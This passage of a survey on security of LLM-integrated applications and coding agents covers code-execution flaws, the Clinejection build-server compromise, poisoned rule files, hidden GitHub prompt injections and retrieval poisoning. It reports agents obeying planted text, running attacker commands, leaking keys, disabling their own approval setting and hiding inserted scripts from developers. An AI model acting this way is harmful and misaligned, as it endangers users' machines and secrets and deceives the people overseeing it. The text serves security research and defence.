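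The tool found 51 such routes in the 11 projects in under a minute, and 44 of them allowed a user to run arbitrary code. Some of the other routes failed because the user had no control over what the dangerous function received. Another reason was that the agent program Auto-GPT ran generated code in a separate container. The researchers counted 20 vulnerabilities in the end and received 13 CVE numbers for them. Seventeen of the 20 pass through a model. The remaining three are conventional flaws that an attacker triggers with an uploaded file or a direct request to the program.

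The team then looked for applications that might be affected and tested 51 of them, 24 with public source code and 27 without. They first checked whether each application ran code, because a model can invent a believable result. One application displayed lines from a file it could not open. To test this, they asked for things that a model can hardly work out without running code, such as the cryptographic hash of a random string. They counted an application as able to run code if it answered at least two of three such questions correctly, and 20 did.

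Next the researchers asked each application to run a harmless system command. If that failed, they tried persuading the model to ignore its restrictions or writing code that could escape a sandbox. Sixteen applications allowed remote code execution. Seven could be attacked without any special technique, seven required persuading the model, and two required code that got around a restriction. In 14 of the 16, the researchers could gain lasting control of the server, and in four they could become its administrator. A seventeenth application was vulnerable only to SQL injection.

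The researchers chose these applications because they appeared to use vulnerable components, so the share they exploited, 17 of 51, is not an estimate for applications in general. The 34 they could not exploit were not necessarily secure, since 13 were malfunctioning and 10 could not run code. Only two had effective protection, which was to run the generated program in the visitor's browser instead of on the server.

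An attacker who controls the server can also harm other visitors. On a local copy of one application, the researchers used the flaw to rewrite the application's source file, whereas the attacker in the job-site experiments could change database records. The altered application could give every later visitor false answers, or work as before but also send the attacker the OpenAI keys that visitors entered.

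### When the model also chooses the tool

In an agent, the model also decides which tool to use, so an attacker's text may have several possible routes through the program. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, give an example from a popular open-source agent that they don't name. One of its tools searched documents and checked the user's permission to see them. It contained these lines, slightly simplified:

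```
if "source_doc" in content:
    return eval(content.split(":")[1])
```

The variable `content` holds the text that the model sends to the tool. If that text contains the term source_doc, the tool runs whatever follows the colon as Python. An attacker therefore had to word a request so that the model would choose this tool from the three available and copy the attacker's text into it. Nobody had asked the model to write a program, and a developer who looked only for features described as running code could easily have missed this one. The project has since fixed the flaw.

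A tool like LLMSmith may also miss it, because the agent looks up the chosen tool while running, so the agent's source code contains no direct call from the chat function to the search tool. The team's program, AgentFuzz, deals with this by fuzzing, or running software on many varied inputs and observing what happens.

AgentFuzz also starts at the dangerous functions and works backwards as far as the source code allows. It then gives a language model the names of the functions and classes along that path. These names usually describe what a tool does, so the model can write a plain-English request that should make the agent use that tool. AgentFuzz sends the request to the running agent and records which functions execute, so it does not have to predict what the agent will choose.

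Most requests miss their target at first, so AgentFuzz has to decide which ones are worth improving. It gives each request a score:

```
score = 0.5 × S + 0.5 × (1 / x) − P
```

S is a language model's rating, from 0 to 10, of how closely the functions that ran match those leading to the sink. The distance x measures how far the run remained from the sink in the program's code, and P is a penalty that grows each time AgentFuzz chooses the same request or route again. With these settings, a perfect match adds five points and a distance of one adds half a point, so the choice depends mainly on the language model's rating.

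AgentFuzz can improve a request in two ways. If the agent used the wrong tool, a language model rewords the request. If the agent used the right tool but a condition in the code was not met, AgentFuzz calculates a value that would meet it, finds the part of the request that the model copied into the tool's input, and puts the new value there. In the example, it would add source_doc and a colon. Once a request reaches the dangerous function, AgentFuzz inserts a harmless command and checks whether the command reaches the function too.

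The researchers tested 20 open-source agents, each with more than 1,000 stars on GitHub. AgentFuzz examined 828 places where these agents called a dangerous function and found 34 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 14 agents. The team confirmed by hand that an attacker could exploit all 34, and had received 23 CVE numbers for them by the time of publication. For 14 of the vulnerabilities, the attacker would also need a trick to get around the model's tendency to refuse or its instructions. The developers of TaskWeaver, for example, had instructed the model to reject requests that posed a security risk, but the code had no equally strict check.

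On the same 20 agents, LLMSmith found ten of these vulnerabilities and raised 332 false alarms. The comparison is somewhat unfair to LLMSmith, because 16 of its misses involved dangerous functions that were not on its list, and it had done much better on libraries, which have simpler routes to the sink. Its designers also intended to check its results by hand, but here that would mean checking 342 reports to find ten vulnerabilities.

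It is less clear how many vulnerabilities AgentFuzz missed. The paper reports a detection rate of 97%, but that figure is based on 35 vulnerabilities, 34 of which AgentFuzz itself had found. The team also checked a random sample of 83 places that AgentFuzz had passed as safe, and found one vulnerability. At that rate there would be nine or ten among the roughly 800 places it passed, though a single case is a poor basis for an estimate. The missed vulnerability was a second-order one, in which the agent stored the attacker's text in one exchange and executed it in the next.

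Both studies tested attacks by a user typing into the application. They don't measure how often a third party could succeed by planting text for the agent to read, although that route would lead to the same dangerous functions. Among later papers, *Autonomy Comes with Costs* reports that 16 of 20 agents had vulnerabilities, 36 in all, that let an attacker exhaust the agent's resources, and *ChainFuzzer* (2026) applies fuzzing to flaws that involve several tools in one workflow. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) collects 116 known vulnerabilities in systems that use language models, in order to test how well models can repair them.

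### Templates, shell commands and web pages

A model's output can also do damage in languages other than Python and SQL. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe the same pattern in other parts of a web application.

Many sites build their pages from templates, which are texts with marked places where a program inserts values. Some template languages also allow expressions that the server evaluates. One agent treated the model's entire answer as a template, so an attacker who got the model to include an expression in its answer could make the server evaluate it and then run operating-system commands. The programmer could have prevented this by writing a fixed template and inserting the answer as a value, which the template engine would have printed without evaluating. This fix closely resembles a parameterised query, and it works because the structure of the page does not depend on the model.

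The shell example involves aws-mcp-server, a program that lets a model manage Amazon's cloud services by running commands (CVE-2025-5277). The server assembled these commands unsafely, so anyone who could supply its input could attach a second command to a legitimate one. Outsiders usually can't access such a server directly, because it runs on a developer's own machine, but they may be able to place an instruction in a source file that the developer's AI assistant reads. The assistant may then attach the extra command.

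For web pages, the paper cites a demonstration by Johann Rehberger against the DeepSeek chatbot in 2024. He asked it to decode a string of apparently meaningless characters. The decoded text contained JavaScript, the language of programs that run inside web pages, and the chat page displayed it in a way that made the browser run it. The script could read the user's login token. Security engineers call this kind of attack cross-site scripting, and the usual remedy is to convert special characters so that the browser shows them as text.

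In all three examples, the flaw is in a component that would be unsafe even without a language model. This supports the paper's claim that the model usually exposes an existing weakness instead of creating one. The claim is less convincing for MathGPT, whose interpreter worked as intended and was installed because a model was going to write programs. A maths site without a model probably wouldn't have offered visitors a general-purpose Python interpreter. The paper excludes applications that generate and run code from its scope, so its claim is about the other sinks.

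The paper's experiment also uses a different sink, a tool that fetches web addresses. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built TicketOracle, a concert site whose assistant could request any address from inside the server. An administration service on the same machine required no password because it accepted requests only from that machine. An attacker could not contact the service directly but could give the assistant its address. This is server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to make requests that the attacker cannot make.

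In April 2026 the researchers tried four direct attacks on seven models, with no restrictions in the prompt. A fifth attack used a planted concert review, which the assistant read when an innocent visitor asked about the event. The last column of the table shows the results of the fifth attack after they added a list of permitted addresses to the prompt and told the model to refuse all others. Each figure is the number of successes in ten attempts.

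| Model | Test whether a service is running | Read user records | Change or delete data | Change data without a visible reply | Planted review, with rules in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
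| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The application was the same in every row, so the choice of model clearly mattered. The exact figures deserve less weight because the ten attempts took place in a single conversation, where the model could see its earlier answers. Claude Opus 4.6 gave shorter and firmer refusals as the attempts went on, and a model that had complied once may have been more likely to comply again. The researchers also didn't adapt their wording to the models that refused.

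The added rules stopped all the direct attacks. Their effect on the planted review is harder to judge. Without the rules, the review succeeded six times with Llama and five times with GPT-oss. With them, it succeeded ten times with Llama and never with GPT-oss. The paper concludes that the same rules can block an attack on one model and strengthen it on another. But the researchers also changed the review to claim that the administration address had been added to the permitted list, so the new wording may explain Llama's result.

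The permitted list was only text in the prompt, so other text could be worded as a change to it. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend that the application check the event number the model supplies and build the address itself. The model could then still supply the wrong concert's number, but it could not determine which service the server contacted.

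## Coding agents that read other people's text

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read and edit source files and run commands. It runs model-written programs to change software, whereas the applications in the last section ran them to answer questions. A developer gives the agent a task in ordinary language, such as fixing a bug or getting an unfamiliar project to start, and the agent works out the steps. Well-known examples are Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

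A coding agent can repeat the steps of a code-generating pipeline dozens of times during one task. Each time, it may read text that the developer has never seen, and an attacker who influences a single shell command may gain control of everything the agent can reach.

### Many entrances

Software projects often accept text from strangers. On GitHub, a site where developers share source code, anyone with an account can open an issue (a message that reports a bug or asks for a feature) or a pull request (a proposed change to the code). A coding agent may read this text, and other text reaches it in less obvious ways.

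| Text | Who can write it | Why the agent reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Issues, pull requests, comments | Anyone with an account | To sort them, answer them or do what they ask |
| README file | The project's maintainers | To learn how to install and use the project |
| Rule files and skills | Maintainers, or strangers who share them online | To learn how it should work |
| Tool descriptions and results | Whoever runs the connected service | To choose a tool and use its answer |
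| Source code, tests, file names | Anyone who contributes code | To understand, change or run the project |
| Error messages | The author of the program that failed | To correct the error |

A rule file sets out how the agent should write code for a project, and a skill is a set of instructions for one kind of job. Developers often download both from people they don't know. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a scan by the security company Snyk that found critical security problems, such as code that steals passwords, in 13.4% of 3,984 published skills.

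The same article lists recorded vulnerabilities for several of these entry points. In the code editor Windsurf, an instruction in a file name could enter the prompt and cause a data leak. In older versions of Cursor, a web page with hidden instructions could cause the agent to run commands without approval. GitHub Copilot's agent could edit the file containing its own approval setting, so text hidden in a source file could cause it to change that setting and stop asking before it ran a command.

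A successful attacker often finds something worth stealing, because an agent on a developer's machine usually runs with the developer's own access and may also store passwords. When a developer approves a command in Claude Code and chooses not to be asked again, the program saves the exact command in a settings file, including any password in it. The security company Apiiro found 2,539 real secrets in copies of this file that were public on GitHub, according to Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub*.

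Agents also run on build servers, which automatically test, package and publish software. These servers hold the keys needed to release a new version to every user. Even without a shell, an agent there can cause harm if it can read private material and post publicly. In *GitLost*, Levi describes how the security company Noma posted an issue in an organisation's public repository and got one of GitHub's own agent workflows to reveal the contents of the organisation's private repositories.

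### From an issue title to a build server

Cline is an open-source coding agent that developers had installed about five million times by early 2026. On 21 December 2025 its maintainers added an automatic job to their GitHub repository. Whenever someone opened an issue, the job had Claude read it and write a first response. Claude could search the code and the web and run shell commands.

Security researcher Adnan Khan found that this exposed Cline's releases to anyone with a GitHub account. Khan's *Clinejection* traces the attack step by step:

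1. The attacker opens an issue. Its title looks like an error report from a tool and adds that Claude must install a certain helper package before it continues.
2. The job copies the title into Claude's prompt, next to the maintainers' instructions.
3. Claude runs the installation command in order to get on with its work.
4. The installer downloads the package and automatically runs a script inside it. The attacker's program is now running on the build server.

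Claude approves an ordinary installation command and never sees the harmful script, which arrives only after the command has started. Khan tested this on a copy of the repository with his own account. Claude Opus 4.5 ran the command every time, but he doesn't say how many attempts he made.

The job had permission only to read the code, which was public, and to write to issues. But it shared a cache, a store of downloaded files kept for reuse, with another job that published a trial version of Cline every night. An attacker could fill the cache with more than ten gigabytes of junk, so that GitHub deleted the older files, and then put altered files in their place. The nightly job would load these files and run the attacker's code with access to its publishing keys, which also worked for the regular version of Cline.

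Only the first part of this route involves a language model. The cache attack was already known, and Khan had published a tool that automated it. But before Cline added Claude, a stranger would have needed some other way to run a program on the build server. In *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account, Rizwan (2026) concludes that giving a model a shell on such a server is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

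### What happened to Cline's users

Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026, tried several more times to reach the company, and published it on 9 February. According to Rizwan, Cline removed the job within half an hour and began to replace its publishing keys, but it deleted the wrong key for npm, the public registry from which developers install JavaScript packages. The next day Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to have working keys. He told Cline, which replied that it had replaced all of them.

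On 17 February somebody used the remaining key to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. Cline later compared it with the previous version, file by file, and found that only the package description had changed. The description had a new version number and an added instruction that installed OpenClaw, another AI agent, on the user's machine. The release was available for about eight hours. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), a notice on the news site LWN about a report by grith.ai, gives a figure of about 4,000 downloads. Fewer people may have been affected, because one person or automated system can download a package several times.

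These users received software they hadn't asked for. Rizwan describes the result as harmless because OpenClaw is a legitimate project, while the grith.ai report points out that OpenClaw is an agent with full system access. The intruder could have used the same key to publish something much worse.

It is less certain how the intruder got the key. Rizwan explains what an attacker could have done through the issue job but presents no record of anyone doing it. Khan noticed unusual failures in the nightly job between 31 January and 3 February that looked like traces of his own cache tool. He considered the issue job the most obvious way in, but wrote that the first step was unclear. The AI Incident Database preserves his statement that he did no overt testing on Cline's real repository. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026), an independent reconstruction, dates the theft to the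 evening of 27 January, attributes it to instructions in issue titles, and finds the evidence more consistent with a security researcher's demonstration than with a malicious campaign.

The theft of the key and the unauthorised release are therefore well established, and prompt injection was probably the first step. Cline has since removed the AI jobs that handled issues and stopped using long-lived keys for npm.

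### Poisoned rule files

Liu, Zhao and colleagues built AIShellJack to measure how easily an attacker can redirect a coding agent. The program places an attacker's instruction in a rule file, opens a software project in a coding agent, gives the agent an ordinary task and records which commands it runs. Its 314 attack instructions cover 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods.

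The researchers tested Cursor and GitHub Copilot on five real projects in four programming languages. The attacks' success rates ranged from 41% to 84% and were similar across languages and models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agents searched for cloud passwords, created new user accounts, changed login settings and scheduled commands to run again later.

The instructions could be vague. One was to find cloud passwords, with no indication of where they might be. The agent first searched the whole disk, then narrowed the search to the user's home directory because the full search was inefficient. Someone writing a conventional malicious script would have had to anticipate how the machine was organised.

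Removing the agent's shell access did not stop every attack. *Your AI, My Shell* (2025), the team's original paper, reports that an agent could still insert the malicious command into the project's source code, where it would run later.

The test conditions behind these figures favour the attacker. A rule file is one of the few places where an agent expects instructions from someone other than the user, so an agent that obeyed it was partly doing what its makers intended. The researchers also placed the file in the project themselves, so the figures don't show how often a developer would download such a file. The results show that these products and models, which date from 2025, could not reliably distinguish a harmful rule from a useful one, but a current agent may do better with the same 314 instructions.

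### Repositories in which the attack is code

An attacker can also put malicious code directly in the project instead of changing the rule files. In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied how much the outcome of such an attack depends on an innocent user's choice of task and wording.

Researchers took 20 real repositories and added code that sends a file from the user's machine to an outside address they controlled. They put this code directly in a configuration or test file for half the tests, and for the other half they had that file call a script hidden deeper in the repository. They combined these two versions with four tasks, four ways of wording the request and three sets of additional instructions for the agent, for a total of 1,920 tests. They ran the tests with Codex and GPT-5.4, and the agent could run any command without asking. An attack counted as successful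 if the outside address received the file.

| Task | Attack succeeded | Agent warned the user |
|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% | 9.4% |
| Install and start the project | 24.9% | 34.9% |
| Add a feature | 14.8% | 1.5% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% | 1.3% |

Each row combines about 480 tests. Zhu and colleagues explain the high figure for running tests by suggesting that an agent installing a project examines the configuration and may notice a suspicious entry, while an agent running tests treats the test files as tools to use. This is plausible, but the attack was in a configuration file for the installation task and in a test file for the other three, so the location may account for part of the difference. Running tests and fixing bugs are easier to compare because both had the attack in a test file. An agent that fixes a bug often runs only a few tests and may never run the file that contains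 the attack.

The user's wording mattered much less. The researchers collected real requests from social media, grouped them by style and rewrote the tasks in three of these styles. Attacks succeeded in 25.8% of tests with the plain wording, 21.1% with chatty and vague requests, 20.5% with very short ones and 26.5% with requests full of typos. Only the difference for very short requests was statistically significant after the researchers controlled for the task and the additional instructions.

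A short request didn't make the agent more careful. In one pair of tests on the same project, the agent used 52 tool calls and six test commands after the plain request, and reached the malicious code. After the short request, it used 37 tool calls and two test commands, and stopped before reaching that code. The agent also completed fewer tasks after short requests (54.7% against 62.3%), so keeping requests short for security would mostly mean getting less work done.

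Security rules in the agent's instructions had a similarly limited effect. They included a ban on running unverified code and a requirement to ask before contacting the network. With these rules, the agent warned the user in 14.8% of tests, compared with 10.1% when it had only ordinary skills, but the warning often came after the code had run. The success rate fell from 25.5% to 22.3%, which is within the margin of error.

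The researchers repeated part of the experiment with other agents. Without additional instructions, attacks succeeded in 22.6% of tests with GPT-5.4 in Codex, but in only 7.7% with the same model in OpenCode, another coding agent. The program around the model evidently affects the success rate, though OpenCode also completed fewer tasks and so may have run less code. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, 6.6%, but this is hard to interpret because the paper's inventory of results lists no completed tasks for it in the same 610 tests.

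This experiment shows that an agent will often run a stranger's code without inspecting it first. The attack isn't strictly prompt injection, because the planted code contained no message to the model, so a filter for suspicious instructions would have found nothing. A person who typed the test command by hand would also have run the code. The experiment had no human comparison group, so it doesn't show whether an agent is more dangerous here than a hurried developer.

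In June 2026, Mozilla's 0DIN security team demonstrated an attack on Claude Code using a repository that contained no malicious code, as described in Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents*. The README gave normal setup instructions, but the software was designed to fail on first use with an error message that listed an initialisation command as the fix. That command fetched text from a domain record controlled by the attacker and ran it in the shell. Claude Code followed the setup steps, met the error and ran the suggested command, which gave the attacker remote control of the machine.

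Each step was routine for a helpful agent. Neither the agent nor a person reviewing the repository could have found the harmful command, because it wasn't there until the last moment. The 0DIN researchers recommend that agents show the user what a command will execute, not just the command. They demonstrated that the attack was possible but did not measure how often it works.

The AI Now Institute showed in July 2026 that planted text could lead Claude Code and Codex to run an attacker's program while the tools were checking a software library for security flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*.

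### A count of hidden instructions on GitHub

In all these experiments, the researchers planted the attacks themselves. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched GitHub for attacks that other people had planted. They examined about 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments. These included all public issues and pull requests created between June and September 2026, about 95 million in total. The rest came from an incomplete public archive that went back to August 2025.

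A GitHub issue can contain HTML comments, which are notes that the site leaves out when it displays the page. A coding agent usually receives the raw text with the comments included, so it can read text that the maintainer doesn't see.

About 4.9 million items contained hidden text. One language model selected those that might be addressed to an AI, and a stronger model checked the selection, which left 13,141. More than half of these contained only text that GitHub had copied from the project's own forms. The researchers reviewed the remaining 5,251 by hand and confirmed 2,281 as messages to an AI. The manual review was necessary because the stronger model had labelled 1,019 items as attacks, and only 32 of them were.

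Most of the messages were not hostile. In 1,519 cases, projects used hidden comments to coordinate their own agents, for example to record that one agent had already taken a task. Another 374 were meant to influence what an agent wrote, often by telling an AI reviewer which language to use. A further 345 were used to restrict agents, get them to identify themselves or trap them. Only 43 were attacks, or about one attack per 3.3 million items.

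Nineteen of the 43 tried to steal passwords or keys, and eight tried to make an agent give a false verdict, for example that someone had already checked an issue. The other 16 tried to use the agent for something else. Eleven of those came from one account, which asked any agent that worked on its issues to promote its projects first. In another, a player of a small chat game requested a new command, with a hidden addition that would award him a million points whenever anyone used the command. He asked the agent to keep the addition secret during review.

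Some attackers had prepared carefully. Nineteen attacks targeted projects of Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic, and nine named the real tools or output fields of the agent they were meant for. In July 2026, someone filed what looked like an ordinary crash report for Google's Gemini CLI, itself a coding agent. Hidden text in the report instructed the agent that looks for duplicate issues to use its shell to copy an access key to a place where a later step might expose it.

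Nakibly and Babo could not always tell an attacker from a researcher. Six of the attacks they counted sent data to services that security researchers often use to prove a flaw. They included these six because such a service can also receive real secrets. Thirty-four of the 43 attacks were still online and unchanged on 10 November 2026. Closing an issue does not delete its text, so an agent can still read it.

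The researchers tested each of the 43 attacks on five current models. Each model played the kind of agent the attack targeted and had four simulated tools, so the researchers could record its commands without running them. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small and fast model, followed eight of the attacks (19%) at least in part. GPT-5.6 Terra and three Claude models followed none.

Claude Opus 5.5 returned no answer to 22 of the 43 items, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 returned none to 16, so in those cases they would not have done the legitimate work either. Each model had only one attempt at each item, and the researchers judged attacks with several steps by the first step alone. Even with no successes in 43 attempts, the true success rate for attacks could be as high as about 7%. Small models are also an obvious choice for a job that runs on every new issue, and seven of the eight successful attacks targeted agents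 that sort issues.

No attack succeeded once the researchers removed the HTML comments, as expected, because the attacks were in those comments. Removing all comments also deletes the messages that projects write for their own agents, so Nakibly and Babo recommend removing hidden text written by outsiders and keeping what a project's own members wrote.

### Attacks outside the count

For issues, pull requests and comments, the search covered only HTML comments, so it would have missed instructions in visible text, such as the title in Khan's attack on Cline. Removing HTML comments does not stop such an attack either. Visible text is a reasonable choice for an attacker when an agent reads each issue within minutes and a person may not look at it until the next day.

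The search also left out commit messages, source code and the instruction files that agents load, so it would have missed the poisoned rule files of AIShellJack, the test files of Zhu and colleagues and the error message in Mozilla's demonstration. It could not reach private repositories. It covered comments only through the archive, which by August 2026 held roughly 2% of the issues that the complete collection recorded. The researchers did examine README files, and found four attacks in those of two million popular repositories and none in those of 250,000 new ones. They describe all their counts as lower bounds.

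At least one real attack has come through an instruction file. In October 2026 the company Forever Security reported finding a file called AGENTS.md on a customer's computer, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026). Codex and other agents look for files with this name and follow the instructions in them. This one resembled a long set of engineering guidelines, but it included an instruction to install a malicious package. Forever's software blocked the installation, so the customer suffered no known harm. Nobody knows how the file got onto the computer, but the company showed that a website can save such a file to the Downloads folder without asking the user.

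In Forever's tests, Codex ran the attacker's package (usually a harmless substitute) in more than 90% of attempts when a user who had already worked in that folder reopened Codex there. Claude Code resisted this approach. Forever then wrote a different file for Claude Code, which redirected its connection to a server Forever controlled and revealed the user's login token about half the time. Forever sells protection against such attacks and chose the test conditions, so these figures need independent confirmation.

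### Why high success rates and few attacks can both be right

A laboratory success rate answers the question of what happens once a suitable attack is in front of a particular agent. The census estimates how often someone has put one there. The expected number of successful attacks depends on both:

```
expected successes = items read × share of items with an attack × success rate
```

Suppose an agent reads 10,000 issues. If one item in 3.3 million contains an attack and attacks succeed 84% of the time, the highest rate from AIShellJack, the expected number of successful attacks is about 0.0025, or roughly one among 400 such agents. An operator could easily run an agent like this for years without trouble, even though most attacks on it would succeed.

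However, the average is misleading for a prominent project that attackers choose to target. The census found four hidden attacks on Gemini CLI between March and August 2026. If each had a 19% chance of success, the rate for the small model in the replay, the chance that at least one would succeed is 57%. This is only an illustration, since the project's real agent may have been better or worse protected.

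The success rates also differ because AIShellJack tested older models with rule files, while the replay tested newer ones with text inside a stranger's bug report. The age of the models can't be the whole explanation, because in October 2026 Forever found that Codex refused a short request to install the package but usually followed the same request inside a long, dull document. Most people who left hidden comments on GitHub probably couldn't test different versions of them on the agent first. A patient attacker can do this with a copy of the agent, as Khan did with Cline's.

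Attackers may also have easier methods than deceiving a language model. Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* (2026) reported that in November 2026 a thief used stolen GitHub logins to open pull requests in 61,764 repositories within a few days. In more than 1,800 of them, the thief ran a program that steals passwords and keys. The stolen data included access tokens for AI tools, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Cursor and Copilot.

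## Vulnerabilities planted in code that runs later

An attacker's text can lead a coding agent to write a program that does what the developer asked but contains a weakness, such as a missing check on a file name. The attacker can then exploit the weakness weeks later, after the developer has tested the program, a colleague has reviewed it, and the company has released it. The agent ran no hostile command and contacted no strange address, so anyone watching it would have seen an ordinary working session.

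Planting a vulnerability in generated code resembles second-order SQL injection, in which a malicious name stored in a database does damage when a later query uses it. With generated code, the stored item is a program that looks legitimate. Fixing the faulty query makes the stored name harmless, but once a model has used an attacker's text to write code, deleting that text from the repository leaves the vulnerability in the company's own source code. The victims may be people who have never used a coding agent, such as customers whose records the program holds.

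### How often models write insecure code without an attacker

Models also leave such weaknesses by accident. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) measured how often six current agents do this. The researchers collected 150 real vulnerabilities in seven programming languages, removed the code around each one, and asked the agents to write it again from a description of what it should do. Each case came in three sizes (a function, a file and a larger part of the program), making 450 tasks. The descriptions never mentioned security. One set of hidden tests checked whether the new code worked, and another attacked it.

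The agents produced working code in 74% to 91% of tasks. The best agent, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure in only 25.1% of tasks, and the weakest did so in 16.4%. GPT-5.6 Sol produced working code in 89.1% of tasks and working, secure code in 24.7%, so about 72% of its working programs failed a security test.

The difference between a safe and an unsafe program can be very small. One task was to import an archive of files in YAML, a text format for structured data. Kimi K3 read the files with the library's default loader, which creates the kinds of program object that a file specifies, a feature an attacker can abuse. It wrote and ran its own tests, and its code passed all 14 functional tests but failed all four security tests. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the library's restricted loader and passed all the tests.

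Wu and colleagues then repeated the tasks with four of the agents and added one sentence asking for secure code. This raised GPT-5.6 Sol's result from 24.7% to 46.2% but raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's by only about one percentage point.

Every task behind these figures came from a place where a programmer had already made a security mistake, and the researchers favoured difficult cases, so the figures don't measure how much of all model-written code is insecure. Other tests have also found high rates. According to *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026), the attacks in BaxBench, a set of tasks that require a complete server application, succeed against around half of the working programs. People make such mistakes too. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) describes a study that tested GitHub Copilot in situations where human programmers had introduced vulnerabilities. Copilot repeated the vulnerable code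 more often than it wrote the repaired version, but less consistently than a human developer would.

The measured rate of vulnerable code also depends on the detection method. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* reports that, in one collection of Copilot's code, an automatic scanner found the expected weakness in 18% of samples, while people who read the code found it in 74%. A rate from one study is therefore a poor baseline for judging an attack in another.

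### Separating the attacker's effect from the baseline

To measure what an attacker adds, researchers run the same tasks twice with the same model and the same method of detection. They change only the text that the attacker controls, and then subtract:

```
attacker's effect = share vulnerable with planted text − share vulnerable without it
```

The measured effect of planted text depends on what replaces it in the comparison run. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026), Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues asked three agents to add a web application to a repository. One version of the repository contained insecure applications, another contained secure ones, and a third contained no other applications. Compared with the third version, insecure applications lowered the share of code that both worked and was secure by an average of 3.4 percentage points, and secure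 applications raised it by 4.4. Comparing only the insecure and secure versions would give a gap of 7.8 points, more than twice the drop caused by the insecure code.

Researchers should also count only the weakness that the attacker chose, because a program may contain unrelated ones. Some weaknesses practically never appear without an attack. A model asked for a simple web page won't make the page load a script from the attacker's server by coincidence, so even one success shows that the attack can work. But models often leave out checks without being attacked, so one missing check doesn't show that the attack worked.

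### Instructions hidden in rule files

AIShellJack's poisoned rule files made agents run commands on the developer's machine. A rule file can also change the code that an agent adds to a project. *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* (Karliner, 2025) describes how the company Pillar Security did this and calls the attack the Rules File Backdoor.

The researchers wrote a rule file that looked like harmless advice about web pages but also contained an instruction in invisible Unicode characters. A person who opened the file saw nothing unusual, but the model received the instruction with the rest of the text. The researchers worded it to present the attacker's change as a security requirement and to forbid the model from mentioning the change to the developer.

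They then asked Cursor's agent for a simple HTML-only page. The page loaded a script from a site standing in for the attacker's, and the agent's reply to the developer didn't mention the script. If the developer had published the page, every visitor's browser would have fetched that script. Pillar demonstrated the same attack on GitHub Copilot. Karliner reports no success rates, so the demonstrations show only that the attack was possible on the products of early 2025.

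Any reviewer could have read the extra line in the finished page, so Karliner's description of the attack as virtually invisible is true only of the instruction. He also lists a weaker encryption method and a gap in a login check as possible goals. Those would be harder to notice, but the attack he shows in detail is the script.

A poisoned rule file can affect a project for a long time, because every developer on the project uses it and anyone who copies the project usually copies the file too. Cursor told Pillar that the risk was the users' responsibility, and kept that position after seeing a more detailed demonstration. GitHub also said that users must review what Copilot suggests, but on 1 May 2025 it began showing a warning on files that contain hidden Unicode text. The warning doesn't help against instructions written in ordinary letters.

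### Bad examples that contain no instruction

Many code generators search a collection of existing code for examples similar to the request and add the best matches to the model's context. Developers often build these collections from public repositories, so an attacker can influence the model by publishing vulnerable code in one of them.

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*, tested this with about 12,000 functions from real projects, each in a vulnerable and a repaired version. At first, the collection held only repaired functions. For each task, the researchers added the vulnerable function that best matched the request, and the search program then chose one example for the model. The table shows the share of generated code that was vulnerable when the search program compared meanings and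 when it compared words.

| Model | Meaning search, clean | Meaning search, one bad example added | Word search, clean | Word search, one bad example added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 42% | 27% | 30% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18% | 34% | 22% | 28% |
| CodeLlama 13B | 29% | 48% | 27% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 25% | 44% | 28% | 33% |

Poisoning raised the share of CodeLlama's code that was vulnerable by 19 points, from 29% to the 48% that the paper's summary emphasises. The effect must have been larger when the model was given a vulnerable example, because the search by meaning selected one in only 38% of cases and the search by words in 5%. The difference in selection rates also explains most of the gap between the two searches' results.

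A language model judged whether the code was vulnerable, and a manual check found 77% to 81% of its verdicts correct. Small differences, such as the three-point difference for GPT-4o with the word search, are therefore weak evidence. The larger differences are harder to attribute to judging errors, because random errors that affect both runs equally would make the attack look weaker than it was.

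Lin and colleagues used vulnerable code that already existed. An attacker can also write an example for a task he expects. Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko (2026), in *CodePoisonRAG*, took repaired functions and put a chosen weakness into each one while keeping its purpose and most of its wording. One of their functions lets a user download a log file. The original builds the file's location like this:

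```
String fullPath = folder.getAbsolutePath() + File.separator + securityCheck(filename);
```

The altered version differs in the last step:

```
String fullPath = folder.getAbsolutePath() + File.separator + filename.trim();
```

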